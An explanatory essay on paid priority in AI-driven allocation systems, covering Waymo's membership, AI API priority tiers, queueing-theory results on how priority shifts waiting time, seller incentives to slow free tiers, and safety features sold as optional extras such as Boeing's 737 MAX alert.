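# Paid priority in AI systems that allocate safety and attention

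## What paid priority is and when other people pay for it

Paid priority is better treatment that an allocating system gives because someone paid for it. An allocating system decides who gets a scarce thing and in what order, such as a clinic's waiting list, a call centre's phone queue or a taxi fleet's dispatch software. AI now makes many of these decisions, and the companies that run it can charge for priority.

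In June 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo announced Waymo Premier, an invite-only membership at $29.99 a month for riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Waymo, 2026). Members get at least 10% of each fare back as credit, up to five free cancellations a month, early access to new cities and a chance to "skip the line with prioritized matching". In the membership's terms, Waymo (2026) promises members a "relatively higher position" in its vehicle assignment queue than non-members who ask for a car at the same time and place. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Debuts $30 Invite-Only Membership With Faster Pickups*, Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week when it invited "tens of thousands" of riders, and it would not disclose how it chose them.

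Premier is a tier, a level of service with its own price. A rider without Premier receives the baseline service and is a non-payer, meaning a person affected by the same system who has not bought the better treatment. Cost shifting occurs when the payer's gain comes partly from a loss to people who did not agree to it.

Suppose five people in one neighbourhood ask for cars within the same minute, and a car comes free every three minutes. In order of request, they wait 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 minutes. If the last of them is a member and goes to the front, she waits 3 minutes instead of 15, and the other four each wait 3 minutes longer, which adds up to the 12 minutes she saved. Real dispatch also depends on where the cars are, so the true figures will be messier. Waymo doesn't give any in its announcement or its terms.

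### The fixed-capacity test

The example suggests a general test of whether paid priority harms people who don't pay. The test compares the system with and without the payment while holding capacity fixed, with the same cars, computers or staff and the same people asking for them. Without the payment, the system orders those people by whatever rule it would otherwise use. If someone who had not paid does better under that rule, the payment was making that person worse off.

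Whether a member's priority delays other riders can change from hour to hour. It delays nobody at four in the morning, when many cars are empty, but probably does on a Saturday night. Waymo applies the priority automatically to every trip, so the same membership can delay other riders on some trips and not on others in the same week. Waymo also says that members may earn credit at a higher rate when cars are scarce, which gives them a reason to request rides then. Transport Topics reports that at the median San Francisco Bay Area fare of $17.25, about four rides a week earn enough credit to cover the membership fee. A regular commuter may therefore get priority at no net cost, while the delay to other riders stays the same.

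Corvalan (2025), in *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues*, works out who gains and who loses when a supplier with a fixed number of places adds a paid fast lane to a free queue. The free queue gets slower, and some people who would have waited in the old one give up on the service. High-income users gain, while low-income users never buy the fast lane and end up worse off. This is true however much they value the service, because the same price hurts a richer person less.

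In Corvalan's theoretical model of a non-profit supplier, middle-income users pay for the fast lane but would prefer the old single queue. Suppose everyone used to wait 30 minutes, and now the free line takes 40 minutes and the paid line takes 10. Someone who minds the price as much as 25 minutes of waiting will pay, because the price and the wait together are as bad for her as a 35-minute wait. That is better than waiting 40 minutes, but worse than the original 30. Strong sales of a priority tier are therefore poor evidence that customers wanted one. The model leaves out whatever good the supplier might do with the money.

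### Four ways the cost can fall on others

The most obvious way paid priority burdens other people is by delaying them, in AI computing as well as on the road. Google's *Priority inference*, a page for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes a tier priced 75 to 100% above the standard rate. Google processes that tier's traffic ahead of standard and discounted traffic, so when the machines are full, other people's requests wait. The wait will often be a matter of seconds, which is a real but usually trivial burden.

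Getting less human attention is worse than waiting longer, because the attention may never come. If software sorts harassment reports for a team of ten moderators and puts those from paying accounts first, the moderators still have the same number of hours, so a non-payer's report is read later, more briefly, or not at all. Everyone who stays in a taxi queue is eventually served, but when reports arrive faster than moderators can read them, the ones at the bottom are never read.

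A payment could also shift physical risk onto other people. If a car's owner paid for faster trips, its software might accept tighter gaps in traffic or cut through a street beside a school. The passenger would save a minute, and pedestrians would face a slightly higher chance of injury. Those pedestrians are non-payers too, although they were never customers or waiting in a queue.

The fourth cost is a worse bargain. When two parties split a fixed sum, anything that better treatment adds to one side's share comes out of the other's. Nijland (2026), who runs the payments consultancy Innopay, argues that as AI agents (systems that act for someone over several steps, such as bargaining or booking) compete over limited stock, priority access or ranking position, one party's gains increasingly match other parties' losses. He sells advice on such matters and offers no measurements of the effect.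 Still, when supply is truly fixed, it is hard to see how one party could get more without another getting less.

### What paid priority is not

A company can sell a better product without taking anything from other customers. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, once introduced three options together to its business customers. Priority Pickup gives a rider "priority over others", in Lyft's words, and is clearly paid priority. Wait & Save gives a discount to riders who agree to wait, so the people who are delayed have accepted the delay and are compensated for it. Preferred rides offer extra legroom, newer cars and top-rated drivers. The legroom takes nothing from other riders if there are roomy cars to spare. But only so many top-rated drivers are on the road at a time, and each one who goes to a Preferred rider is unavailable to the rest, so a Preferred ride is partly a better product and partly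 priority over other riders.

Price discrimination means charging different people different prices for the same thing. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study of the grocery platform Instacart, found that 74% of the items it checked had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. People may fairly object to that, but the objection is different from the one to paid priority. The shopper who paid $4.79 didn't get better eggs or get them sooner, and nobody went without because of her.

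Need-based priority orders cases by urgency or expected harm, regardless of what anyone has paid. It is easy to confuse with paid priority when sellers describe paid priority in terms of need. Google, for example, suggests its priority tier for "live ticket triaging". Triage means sorting cases by urgency when a service cannot take them all at once. One of Google's code samples sends a critical support ticket through the tier, and another sends a request to analyse users' sentiment. Both go ahead of standard traffic because the order depends on the tier the developer chose, so a critical ticket sent at the standard rate would rank behind the sentiment analysis.

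Fees that pay for new capacity are harder to judge because the test deliberately holds capacity fixed. If membership fees put extra cars on the road, non-members might wait no longer than before. The comparison should then be between baseline service with the whole scheme and without it. *Paid Prioritization with Content Competition* (2020) models fast lanes for internet traffic. Its conclusion about users' welfare assumes that unpaid traffic keeps its old quality because separate lanes carry the paid traffic. If capacity is fixed, fewer resources remain for unpaid traffic, and the conclusion may not hold.

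A tier's name doesn't show whether it adds capacity or takes it from other customers. *Amazon Bedrock service tiers*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a Priority tier, whose requests move ahead of standard ones even when demand is high, and a Reserved tier, in which a customer pays for a set amount of capacity for one or three months. The Reserved tier creates new capacity only if AWS adds machines to match. If AWS sets aside machines it already had, everyone else shares what remains. A company that justifies a priority fee by saying it funds expansion should be able to show that it has added capacity.

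### Some hard cases

An ambulance easily passes the test, even though it delays every driver who pulls over for it. It would still go first if nobody paid, because the patient's need gives it the right of way, so payment doesn't cause the delay. The same ambulance would fail the test if its operator sold rides under siren to people late for a flight.

Paid early boarding narrowly fails the test. The plane leaves when everyone is on it, so a passenger who pays to board first doesn't delay anyone's arrival. But she takes an earlier place in line, and perhaps the last space in the overhead locker, that someone else would have had if she hadn't paid. The test identifies whether other people lose something but doesn't measure how much. Here the loss is small enough that few people would want a law against it.

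A fast lane that runs on idle computers can still make other users wait, depending on what "idle" means. The test counts machines that are switched on and waiting as capacity. If free users are queuing while a company keeps spare machines for those who pay, removing the payment would let the free users in, so the lane does delay them. It is harmless only if the machines are released as soon as others need them. Google's *Flex inference* works in a similar way, but its customers pay less for lower priority. They get half the standard rate for work on off-peak capacity, which Google may interrupt when standard traffic rises. Flex customers take little capacity from anyone, and they have agreed to be served last.

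Private tutoring for a competitive exam shows why the test has to be used together with the definition of paid priority. If there are 100 places and tutoring lifts one candidate from 105th to 95th, someone else loses a place that they would have kept without the paid lessons. But the examiners treated both candidates alike and ranked them by their marks. The tutored candidate paid for a better performance, and the examiners gave nothing in return for the money. The tutoring is therefore a paid advantage that harms someone else, but it isn't paid priority. It would become paid priority if the examiners sold extra marks.

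Buying a stronger AI model for a negotiation at first resembles the tutor example. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experimental market among 69 of the company's employees, in which agents built on its Claude models haggled over real belongings. In two of four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

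The models were assigned at random and nobody paid for the better one, so the experiment measures the effect of a gap in model strength, not how a market for stronger models would work. If people did pay, this would count as cost shifting under the test, because the person with the weaker model would get a better price if both sides had the same model. Some of the stronger model's benefit may not come from the other side, since Opus users also closed about two more deals each, and a deal can benefit both parties. Whether paying for a stronger model counts as paid priority depends on who supplies the agents. Two rival firms that each help their own customer are much like two tutors. But a firm that supplies both sides, as Anthropic did, decides who gets the stronger agent, and it is selling priority if it charges for that agent.

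### What AI changes

People have long sold better places in line, but a second queue used to need a second desk and someone to check tickets. In Google's service, a developer asks for priority by setting one field in a request, so treatment can differ for each person, and even for each request, at almost no cost. Companies already have data detailed enough to do this. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in January 2025 that retailers can track details as small as mouse movements and use them to tailor prices. The same data could set a person's place in a queue, although the staff's findings concern only prices.

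The difference is also hard to see. Airline passengers can watch the other line move, but a person waiting at the kerb for a driverless car cannot see the assignment queue, or tell whether the wait is due to a busy evening or to members going first. Even though shoppers could each see their own egg price on screen, it took an organised effort to find that the prices differed. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners recruited 437 volunteers to fill the same baskets at the same moment, and could use the results of only 193. Exposure had an effect, as Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025 after the study raised alarm (Fortune, 2025).

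To detect paid priority, investigators would need to run a paired test, sending matched requests that differ only in what the customer pays. This is harder than comparing prices because each request for a car joins the queue being studied and may change it.

People on the losing side may not realize it. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically whichever model had made them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed. People who pay for priority may not know whether they received it, either. *Lyft Lawsuit Claims ‘Priority Pickup’ Option, Despite Cost, Does Not Guarantee Faster* describes a suit alleging that Lyft does not consistently deliver the quicker pickups it charges for, which a rider would struggle to check from a single trip. Disclosure is easy to provide. Google marks each response with the tier that served it, but the mark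 goes to the developer who made the request and does not inform the people whose requests waited.

Finally, one company may serve both the payer and the person who loses out. Waymo's software matches members and non-members to the same cars, whereas a tutor has no power over the candidates competing with their student. Waymo sets the membership fee and may change the benefits at its sole discretion. It also controls the ordinary service, which makes membership worth more when the wait is longer.

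## Buying a place in a queue, and the seller's interest in a slow queue

In the taxi example, the other four riders together lost the 12 minutes the member saved. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that much the same holds for a wide range of queues. It also shows that going first is worth more when the ordinary line is slow. The company selling priority often controls how slow that line is.

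### How priority moves waiting time

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, set out the basic model of a priority queue while working for the United States Navy. His example was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages overtake routine ones. In the two-class version, whenever the server (a clerk, a radio channel or a computer) finishes a job, it takes the first-class customer who has waited longest. It takes second-class customers only when the first-class line is empty, and it never interrupts a job. Priority in Cobham's example depends on need, but the arithmetic is the same when people buy their way into the first class.

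Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that changing which class of customers goes first does not change the sum Σ ρW. Here W is a class's average wait, and ρ is the share of the server's time the class uses, which equals its arrival rate times its average service time. Serving some customers sooner therefore makes others wait longer. If every class's jobs take equally long on average, the average wait over all customers also stays the same.

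The average wait can fall if short jobs go ahead of long ones, because each long job then holds up fewer people. Supermarkets apply this when they open a till for small baskets. Selling priority doesn't shorten the average wait unless the people who pay happen to have the shorter jobs.

*On Kleinrock's Theorem* gives the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's version of the law's conditions. The server must never stand idle while someone waits, the order of service must not affect when people arrive or how long their jobs take, and nobody may interrupt a job. However, Kleinrock (1967), in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*, showed that the law also holds in a case where an interrupted job later resumes from where it stopped.

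Real services sometimes break each of these conditions. A company may keep machines idle in case a paying customer turns up, which adds to the total waiting time. An interrupted computing job may have to start again, so the server repeats some work. People facing a longer free line may give up, as they do in Corvalan's model. Their leaving shortens the line for the rest, but they go without the service.

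### A worked example

Customers arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.8 a minute. Arrivals are Poisson, meaning that one is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. Job lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, so many jobs are short and a few are long. The server finishes every job it starts, and it is busy 80% of the time. If it serves customers in order of arrival, they wait 4 minutes on average before their turn.

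If a share *f* of the customers buy priority, everyone who arrives must still wait for the job in progress, which takes 0.8 minutes on average, counting zero when there is no job. Payers then wait only for the payers already in line, while the others wait for everyone in line and for any payers who arrive later and overtake them. Kleinrock's formula gives average waits of 0.8/(1 − 0.8*f*) minutes for payers and 4/(1 − 0.8*f*) minutes for the others.

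| Share who pay | Payers' wait (minutes) | Others' wait (minutes) | Gain from paying (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nobody | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 75% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Almost everybody | 4 | 20 | 16 |

The average wait is 4 minutes in every row. When 25% of customers pay, for instance, they wait 1 minute and the rest wait 5. When everyone pays, nobody is left to overtake, so they all wait 4 minutes, as they did when priority was not for sale.

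Each purchase puts more pressure on the people who haven't bought, as the last column shows. The first buyer saves 3.2 minutes. Each further buyer slows the priority line a little and the ordinary line much more, so priority saves more time. If everyone would pay $1 to avoid a minute's wait and priority costs $5, the first customer won't buy it. But once about 45% of customers have it, priority saves more than 5 minutes, and everyone still in the ordinary line does better by paying. When everyone has paid, they are all $5 poorer and wait the same 4 minutes as when nobody had priority. At a price of $3, the first customer buys at once and the rest follow.

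Each person in this example is right to pay, given what the others are doing, because paying saves them more than the price. Anyone who then refused to pay would wait 20 minutes. The seller could raise the price to nearly $16 before anyone would gain by dropping out.

In Kleinrock's 1967 paper, each customer can offer any sum, which he calls a bribe, without seeing how long the line is. With the numbers above and a wide spread of bids, someone who offers nothing waits 20 minutes on average, while the highest bidders wait just over 0.8 minutes.

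The ordinary line can also stop moving for good. In *Priority Assignment*, Cobham (1955) corrected his earlier claim that his formula held when more work comes in than the system can handle. According to Kleinrock, if 1.25 customers arrive each minute and each needs a minute of service, the fifth who bid least face a wait that grows without limit. The other four fifths are served after a finite wait, as if the lowest bidders weren't there.

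### When selling priority reduces total harm

The case for selling places is that an hour's wait hurts some people more than others. In the worked example with 25% paying, if each minute of waiting costs a payer $2 and anyone else 50 cents, the waiting costs every 100 customers a total of $350 when they are served in order of arrival. Priority lowers the total to $237.50, because the payers' losses fall by $150 and the others' rise by $37.50.

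Kleinrock generalized this argument. He gives each customer an "impatience factor", the number of dollars that each second of waiting costs them. He shows that, for a fixed average bribe, the total cost is lowest when more impatient people always bribe more. By the conservation law, the total amount of waiting cannot change, so the cost is lowest when the people who lose the most per second have the shortest waits. This result depends only on the ranking of the bribes.

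A price may also keep away people whose visit is worth less to them than the delay it causes others. In *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995), customers bid for priority. When their service times all follow the same exponential distribution, the bidding produces the order of service and the pattern of arrivals that are best for society as a whole.

The weak point of Kleinrock's analysis is its treatment of income. He says that a customer's bribe will grow with wealth as well as with dislike of waiting, but his calculation measures all harm in dollars and counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. A banker who would pay $2 to save a minute therefore ranks above a cleaner who can spare 50 cents, even if the cleaner will lose a shift by being late and the banker is going home.

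Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that each minute of waiting does 50 cents of harm to the payers and $2 to everyone else, perhaps because the payers are rich and in no hurry. Selling priority then raises the total harm from $650 to $762.50 for every 100 customers. The sales figures would look the same in both cases. Willingness to pay doesn't show whether the reason is urgency or wealth, so someone has to find out why people pay to know whether priority helps.

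### Why a seller may prefer a slow queue

Suppose the operator in the worked example doubles the speed of its server while a quarter of its customers are paying for priority. Those customers now wait about 13 seconds and everyone else about 22. Priority now saves 9 seconds instead of 4 minutes, so a customer who values time at $1 a minute would pay 15 cents for it instead of $4. Everyone waits less, but the operator loses nearly all of its income from selling priority.

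Long before AI, the economist Gunnar Myrdal suggested that corrupt officials slow down their work to attract bribes. Lui (1985) pointed out that slowing down doesn't obviously bring in more money. If the queue gets too slow, some customers don't join it, and those who stay may not want to pay more. Each customer's bribe also affects what everyone else should offer. An official who works faster can serve more people and collect more bribes, so a slow queue is most profitable when customers have nowhere else to go.

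*Decentralized regulation of a queue* supports the worry in a different setting. A seller who runs the bidding for profit chooses a service speed at or below the best one for society. So the bidding can put customers in a good order but leave the whole queue too slow. This result compares the seller's speed with an ideal, though, not with the speed the same seller would have chosen if it could not sell priority.

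Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim made that second comparison in *Net Neutrality and Investment Incentives* (2010). Their seller is a broadband company that can either treat all traffic alike, as net neutrality rules require, or sell first place to one of the firms that send content over its network. More capacity improves the connection, so households will pay more for it, but it also shrinks the advantage of going first, so content firms will pay less for priority. Whether selling priority reduces investment therefore depends on how much added capacity lowers the revenue from priority. If it lowers that revenue a lot, a company allowed to sell priority invests less than one that is not, but if the loss is small, it may invest more.

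For an AI company, the two effects depend on who is in the slow queue. The company has reason to keep developers on an ordinary paid plan happy, because they can switch to a rival. Free users pay nothing, so improving their service brings in money only if they later subscribe or generate other revenue, such as from advertising. The company's incentive to leave the baseline slow should therefore be strongest when the baseline is free.

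A seller can also make the cheap version worse without giving anything to the people who pay more. Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, explained in 1849 why some railways ran third-class carriages with bare wooden benches and no roof. A roof would have cost little, but the companies left it off because passengers who could afford second class might otherwise have bought third-class tickets.

When a company leaves off the roof, or slows a line that it could speed up at no cost, the loss to the people at the bottom is waste, whereas reordering a queue gives one person the minute that another loses. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) cites work by Philipp Afèche showing that a seller can sometimes raise its revenue by deliberately delaying patient customers. The delay keeps impatient customers from choosing the cheap option. It also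 breaks the first condition of the conservation law, because a server may sit idle while people wait.

Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee showed in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that selling a deliberately worse version of a product can still leave everyone better off. One of their examples is a cheaper IBM laser printer that was the same machine as the more expensive one, but with added instructions that made it pause, so it printed 5 pages a minute instead of 10.

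Adding a slow version of a product can help both the buyers and the seller. Suppose a business would pay up to $1,000 for a fast printer or $600 for a slow one, and a home user would pay up to $450 for the fast one or $400 for the slow one. Ignoring production costs, a company with only the fast model earns the most by charging $1,000 and selling only to the business. If it adds a slow model at $390, it must cut the fast model's price to $790 to keep the business from buying the slow one. The business then saves $210, the home user gets a printer, and the company takes in $1,180 instead of $1,000.

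Whether selling a slower model leaves people better off overall depends on whether the home user would otherwise have gone without a printer. With three home users instead of one, a company with a single model would charge $450 and sell four fast printers for a total of $1,800. With two models it takes in $1,960, so it still slows some printers down. The business pays $340 more than it would with a single model. Each home user comes out $10 ahead, because the lower price more than makes up for a slower machine that they value at $50 less. Together, the buyers and the company are $150 worse off.

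The same question applies to a free chatbot. If its maker would otherwise offer no free version, then a slow or limited one is a gain for the people who use it. Priority may even make the free version possible. In Kleinrock's second model, a payer's job interrupts a cheaper one, so free users don't delay payers at all. But if the maker would have run a decent free service anyway, making it worse is a loss for its users.

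*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) gives some reason to think that AI companies don't need to damage their slower tiers. It models a single seller of AI processing whose buyers differ in budget, amount of work and urgency. The most profitable speed to assign each buyer is the speed that buyer prefers, so nobody gains by lying about how urgent their work is. The seller chooses how much computing to supply as well as what to charge, so the model fits a company planning next year's data centres better than one whose machines are already full.

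### What AI providers sell to developers

Most large AI companies now charge developers according to how soon they want an answer. According to Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026), in March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at the standard rate. Flex, the discount tier for customers who could wait, cost $1.25. The priority tier was about one and a half times as fast as standard and cost $5.00, four times the Flex price for the same model.

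*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) offers an economic explanation for such menus. It treats urgency as how quickly an answer loses its value. In its model, sellers do best by offering patient customers larger amounts at a lower price per unit, as the discount tiers do. The explanation doesn't cover the choice between small and large models, which reflects the cost of training them and the tasks they suit.

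OpenAI's Flex customers, like Google's, have agreed to the delay. Maginative's *OpenAI Introduces 'Flex Processing'* reported that OpenAI warned at the launch of slower answers and "occasional resource unavailability". The priority tiers, by contrast, delay people who were paying the normal price. Mistral's *Priority Tier*, for example, sends eligible requests through a separate queue ahead of standard traffic when load is high.

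Priority at Google matters most during an overload, when a service has to drop some requests to keep running. Google promises never to drop priority requests for this reason, but it limits how much priority each customer can use, by default to 0.3 times that customer's standard rate limit. Such a cap protects both the people who don't pay and the value of what the payers bought. In the worked example, holding payers to 30% of traffic would keep everyone else's wait at 5.3 minutes, however many people wanted to buy priority. Google's cap is looser, because a customer using far less than its standard limit could send nearly all its requests as priority.

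OpenAI renamed its priority tier Fast mode on 30 July 2026. It also sells a separate tier called Ultrafast, according to its *Fast mode FAQ*. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises speeds up to 2.5 times faster on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and steadier speeds than standard "even during peak demand". The new name fits because the tier generates answers faster as well as moving customers up the queue.

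OpenAI's Fast mode documents don't explain how it speeds up answers, and an outsider can't tell which method it uses. One common way is to have each machine work on fewer requests at once, which lowers the total number it can handle. If OpenAI does that, the second condition of the conservation law fails because the fast customers' jobs use more of the machine than they would in the ordinary line. The other customers then lose more time than the fast ones save. If OpenAI uses additional or different machines for Fast mode, the other customers may lose no time.

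The guarantees to paying customers are limited too. OpenAI guarantees GPT-5.6 Sol users in Fast mode more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time, but for its newer GPT-6.2 models it guarantees only 99.9% uptime. When Fast mode was called Priority, one customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, that neither the responses nor the usage dashboard gave the figures needed to check the promised speed. OpenAI does mark each response with the tier that served it. It charges the standard price when it moves a Fast request to standard processing, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes the same policy for Grok's priority tier.

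Anthropic has partly stopped selling priority. Its *Service tiers* labels the tiers for developers "legacy" and limits the Priority Tier to organisations that had already committed to buying capacity. Their requests still go ahead of all others. Anthropic also still sells individuals "priority access to Claude during high-traffic periods" as part of its Pro subscription.

The terms are much vaguer about the people who don't pay for priority:

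| Service | What payers are offered | What others are offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, for developers | Answers in seconds, and no dropped requests in an overload | Standard: answers in "seconds to minutes". Flex: a target of 1 to 15 minutes, with requests that Google may drop |
| OpenAI, for developers | 99.9% uptime, and a minimum speed on some older models | Standard processing, with no minimum speed given alongside the Fast mode guarantees |
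| Anthropic, for developers | A place ahead of all other requests | "Best-effort availability" |
| Anthropic's Claude app | Priority at busy times | A number of free messages that varies with demand |

None of these terms limits how much paid traffic may slow everyone else. If upgrades by other customers made a standard customer's requests take twice as long next year, the provider would not have broken any promise.

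### Free users and scarce computers

Free users have the weakest position. In November 2025, Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* told them that their number of messages would vary with demand, and that the company might add other limits "to ensure fair access to all users". It gave no minimum. In September 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* promised subscribers at least five times the free allowance per session at peak hours, so they had no fixed minimum either. If Anthropic halved the free allowance, it could also halve the amount guaranteed to subscribers without breaking this promise.

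Companies have faced real shortages of computing power and have often rationed it by price. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. It therefore gave its new GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan and made those on the $20 plan wait until more chips arrived. A month earlier Altman had written that OpenAI was losing money even on the $200 plan, because people used it more than expected.

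Anthropic's subscribers had a similar experience that year. Tech.co's *New Rate Limit Introduced For Anthropic’s Claude* reports that Anthropic introduced new weekly limits after at least seven full or partial outages in a month. People on Max, the most expensive plan, could buy more usage when they ran out. Some users had already complained about tighter limits that Anthropic introduced without telling them.

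In March 2026 Anthropic made each session's allowance run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an employee explained the change on X after days of complaints. He said about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The figure was around 2% for people on the largest Max plan, and Pro subscribers were the worst affected.

Those Pro subscribers had paid for priority over free users but still fared worse than people who had paid more. When there are several tiers, everyone below the top one is in the position of a non-payer relative to those who pay more. But the 2% figure doesn't prove that Anthropic protected its highest-paying customers in March. People with much larger allowances are less likely to reach their limits, even if the company tightens all limits equally.

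No public evidence shows that AI companies keep their cheaper services slow on purpose. The outages suggest a real shortage, because a company with spare machines would be unlikely to let the service fail for customers paying $200 a month. Competition also gives each company a reason to add capacity, which a railway with the only line to a town did not have. A company that loses money on each free message has a reason to allow fewer of them, whether or not it wants to push people towards a subscription.

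But outsiders cannot easily separate these reasons, since a limit that saves money also makes the subscription more attractive. The best evidence would be the speed of the free or standard service at quiet times, because a shortage of machines cannot explain slow service when many of them are idle. But only the companies have records of how busy their machines are.

### Whether the biggest spenders should go first

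Even a company that cares only about revenue may do badly by always serving its best customers first. *Premium Customer, Quickest Service?*, published by the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan in August 2026, announced research from the university's Ross School of Business that challenges this practice for services run by AI agents. The announcement doesn't name the study, but it is very probably a 2026 paper by Abdolmaleki, Duenyas and Kapuscinski, which deals with the same question.

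Its main result, as Elmachtoub and colleagues summarise it, is that in the most profitable or otherwise best arrangement the model allows, more valuable jobs get more computing and take at least as long from arrival to completion as less valuable ones. This is because the effort put into an AI system's answer can vary. Cobham's radio channel had to send the message it was given, but an AI system can spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a question, and the longer effort may give a better answer.

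The more valuable job need not go first. A law firm might ask for an analysis that takes 20 minutes just as a shopper asks a question that takes one minute. If the law firm goes first, it gets its answer after 20 minutes and the shopper gets hers after 21. If the shopper goes first, she gets her answer after one minute and the law firm gets its answer after 21. Serving the shopper first saves her 20 minutes and delays the law firm by one.

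This result is less good for non-payers than it sounds. The time from arrival to completion includes the computing itself, so the result doesn't mean that big spenders wait longer to start. Also, if a company has a fixed number of machines and gives the law firm 20 minutes of computing instead of 5, other people's requests have 15 fewer minutes to share, whatever order they run in. Those people may get shallower answers, which are harder to notice than a delay.

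Elmachtoub and colleagues study customers who differ in how much they mind waiting. In their model with two kinds of customer, they find that when enough customers are patient, the best plan can be to give the patient ones short answers and serve them first. These short jobs delay the few impatient customers only a little. But no price list can produce this order, because impatient customers would choose the quick option. A company that sells places therefore has to serve impatient customers first, even when another order would do more good.

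They estimate how much benefit that restriction loses, using published trials of GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks at five levels of effort. In the worst of their cases with two kinds of customer, the best price list loses 53.4% of the benefit that a planner who knew each customer's patience could achieve. With many kinds of customer and a separate level of effort for each, the problem disappears, because the best plan then serves impatient people first and gives them less computing, and a suitable set of prices leads customers to choose that plan themselves.

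## Safety features sold as optional extras

Some companies leave a safety feature that would cost little to supply out of the standard product and charge extra for it, much as Dupuit's railways left the roof off their cheapest carriages. Charging more for an armoured car is not an example of this, because armour is expensive to build. But once someone has written the code for a warning that uses sensors already in the car, adding it to another car costs almost nothing.

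Buying an optional safety feature usually takes nothing from anyone else, so it doesn't push other people back in a queue. As with a free chatbot that is slower than the paid version, people who don't pay are worse off only if the company would otherwise have given everyone the better version, and outsiders can rarely be sure that it would have.

### When someone else bears the risk

A hobbyist who buys a cheap saw without an automatic blade stop mostly risks his own fingers. If he knows about the danger, there is a reasonable case for letting him save the money.

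The case for selling safety features as optional extras is weaker when the buyer's choice affects other people. When automatic braking was optional, a driver who declined it also decided for pedestrians. Carmakers in the United States later agreed to make it standard. An airline chooses equipment for its passengers, and a government department chooses security software for citizens whose letters it keeps. Someone who doesn't pay a social network for protection from impersonation leaves their contacts exposed to scams by impostors.

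Suppose a feature costs $200 and prevents, on average, $100 of harm to the buyer and $500 of harm to others. It is well worth fitting because it prevents $600 of harm in total, but a buyer who thinks only of herself will decline it. Low sales of a safety extra are therefore poor evidence that it isn't worth fitting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing offered airlines an optional cockpit indicator of this angle. A separate AOA Disagree alert was meant to warn pilots on every plane when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing's software made the alert depend on the optional indicator, so the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, an account of a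 congressional investigation.

Boeing put off the software fix for three years, until 2020. Representatives DeFazio and Larsen sent a letter asking for a review of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handled the matter. They wrote that Boeing kept building planes with the nonworking alert and concealed the fault from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. Boeing acknowledged the problem only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018.

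That crash and a second one killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) traced both to MCAS, flight-control software that a faulty sensor set off. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, although every plane carried two. The committee did not blame the missing alert. Committee members explained in *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* that they had highlighted the alert "not because we believed it was a safety issue" but because it showed lax accountability. The FAA's acting head had told them that safety rules didn't require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every plane. DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton (2021) record that Boeing also said safety wasn't at stake, and noted that an employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed to the delay.

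Indonesia's accident investigators considered the alert more important. They listed its absence among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because without the alert, crews could not report it and mechanics lost a clue to the faulty sensor.

Boeing sold the indicator, disabled the alert by mistake, and then chose to leave the mistake in place, so it is imprecise to say, as people sometimes do, that Boeing put a price on its passengers' safety. A working alert would have warned pilots that a sensor was wrong, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on that sensor. Having MCAS compare both sensors was the more important protection, and airlines that bought the indicator didn't get that either.

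### Microsoft's premium logs

The link between payment and protection is clearer in an attack on Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group linked to the Chinese government entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The hackers could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

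The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of mailbox access for anything unusual. They could see this log only because the department had bought a more expensive government licence with premium logging. The discovery also depended on the staff, who investigated the alerts and called Microsoft even though the rule had raised false alarms before.

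Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion before the call. It then found the 21 other organisations, including the Commerce Department, which it notified a week later. So one customer's premium licence helped to protect others who might not have had one. This is the reverse of cost shifting. It is also a reason not to leave the purchase to each customer, because the State Department had no reason to count the benefit to the other victims when it decided whether to buy.

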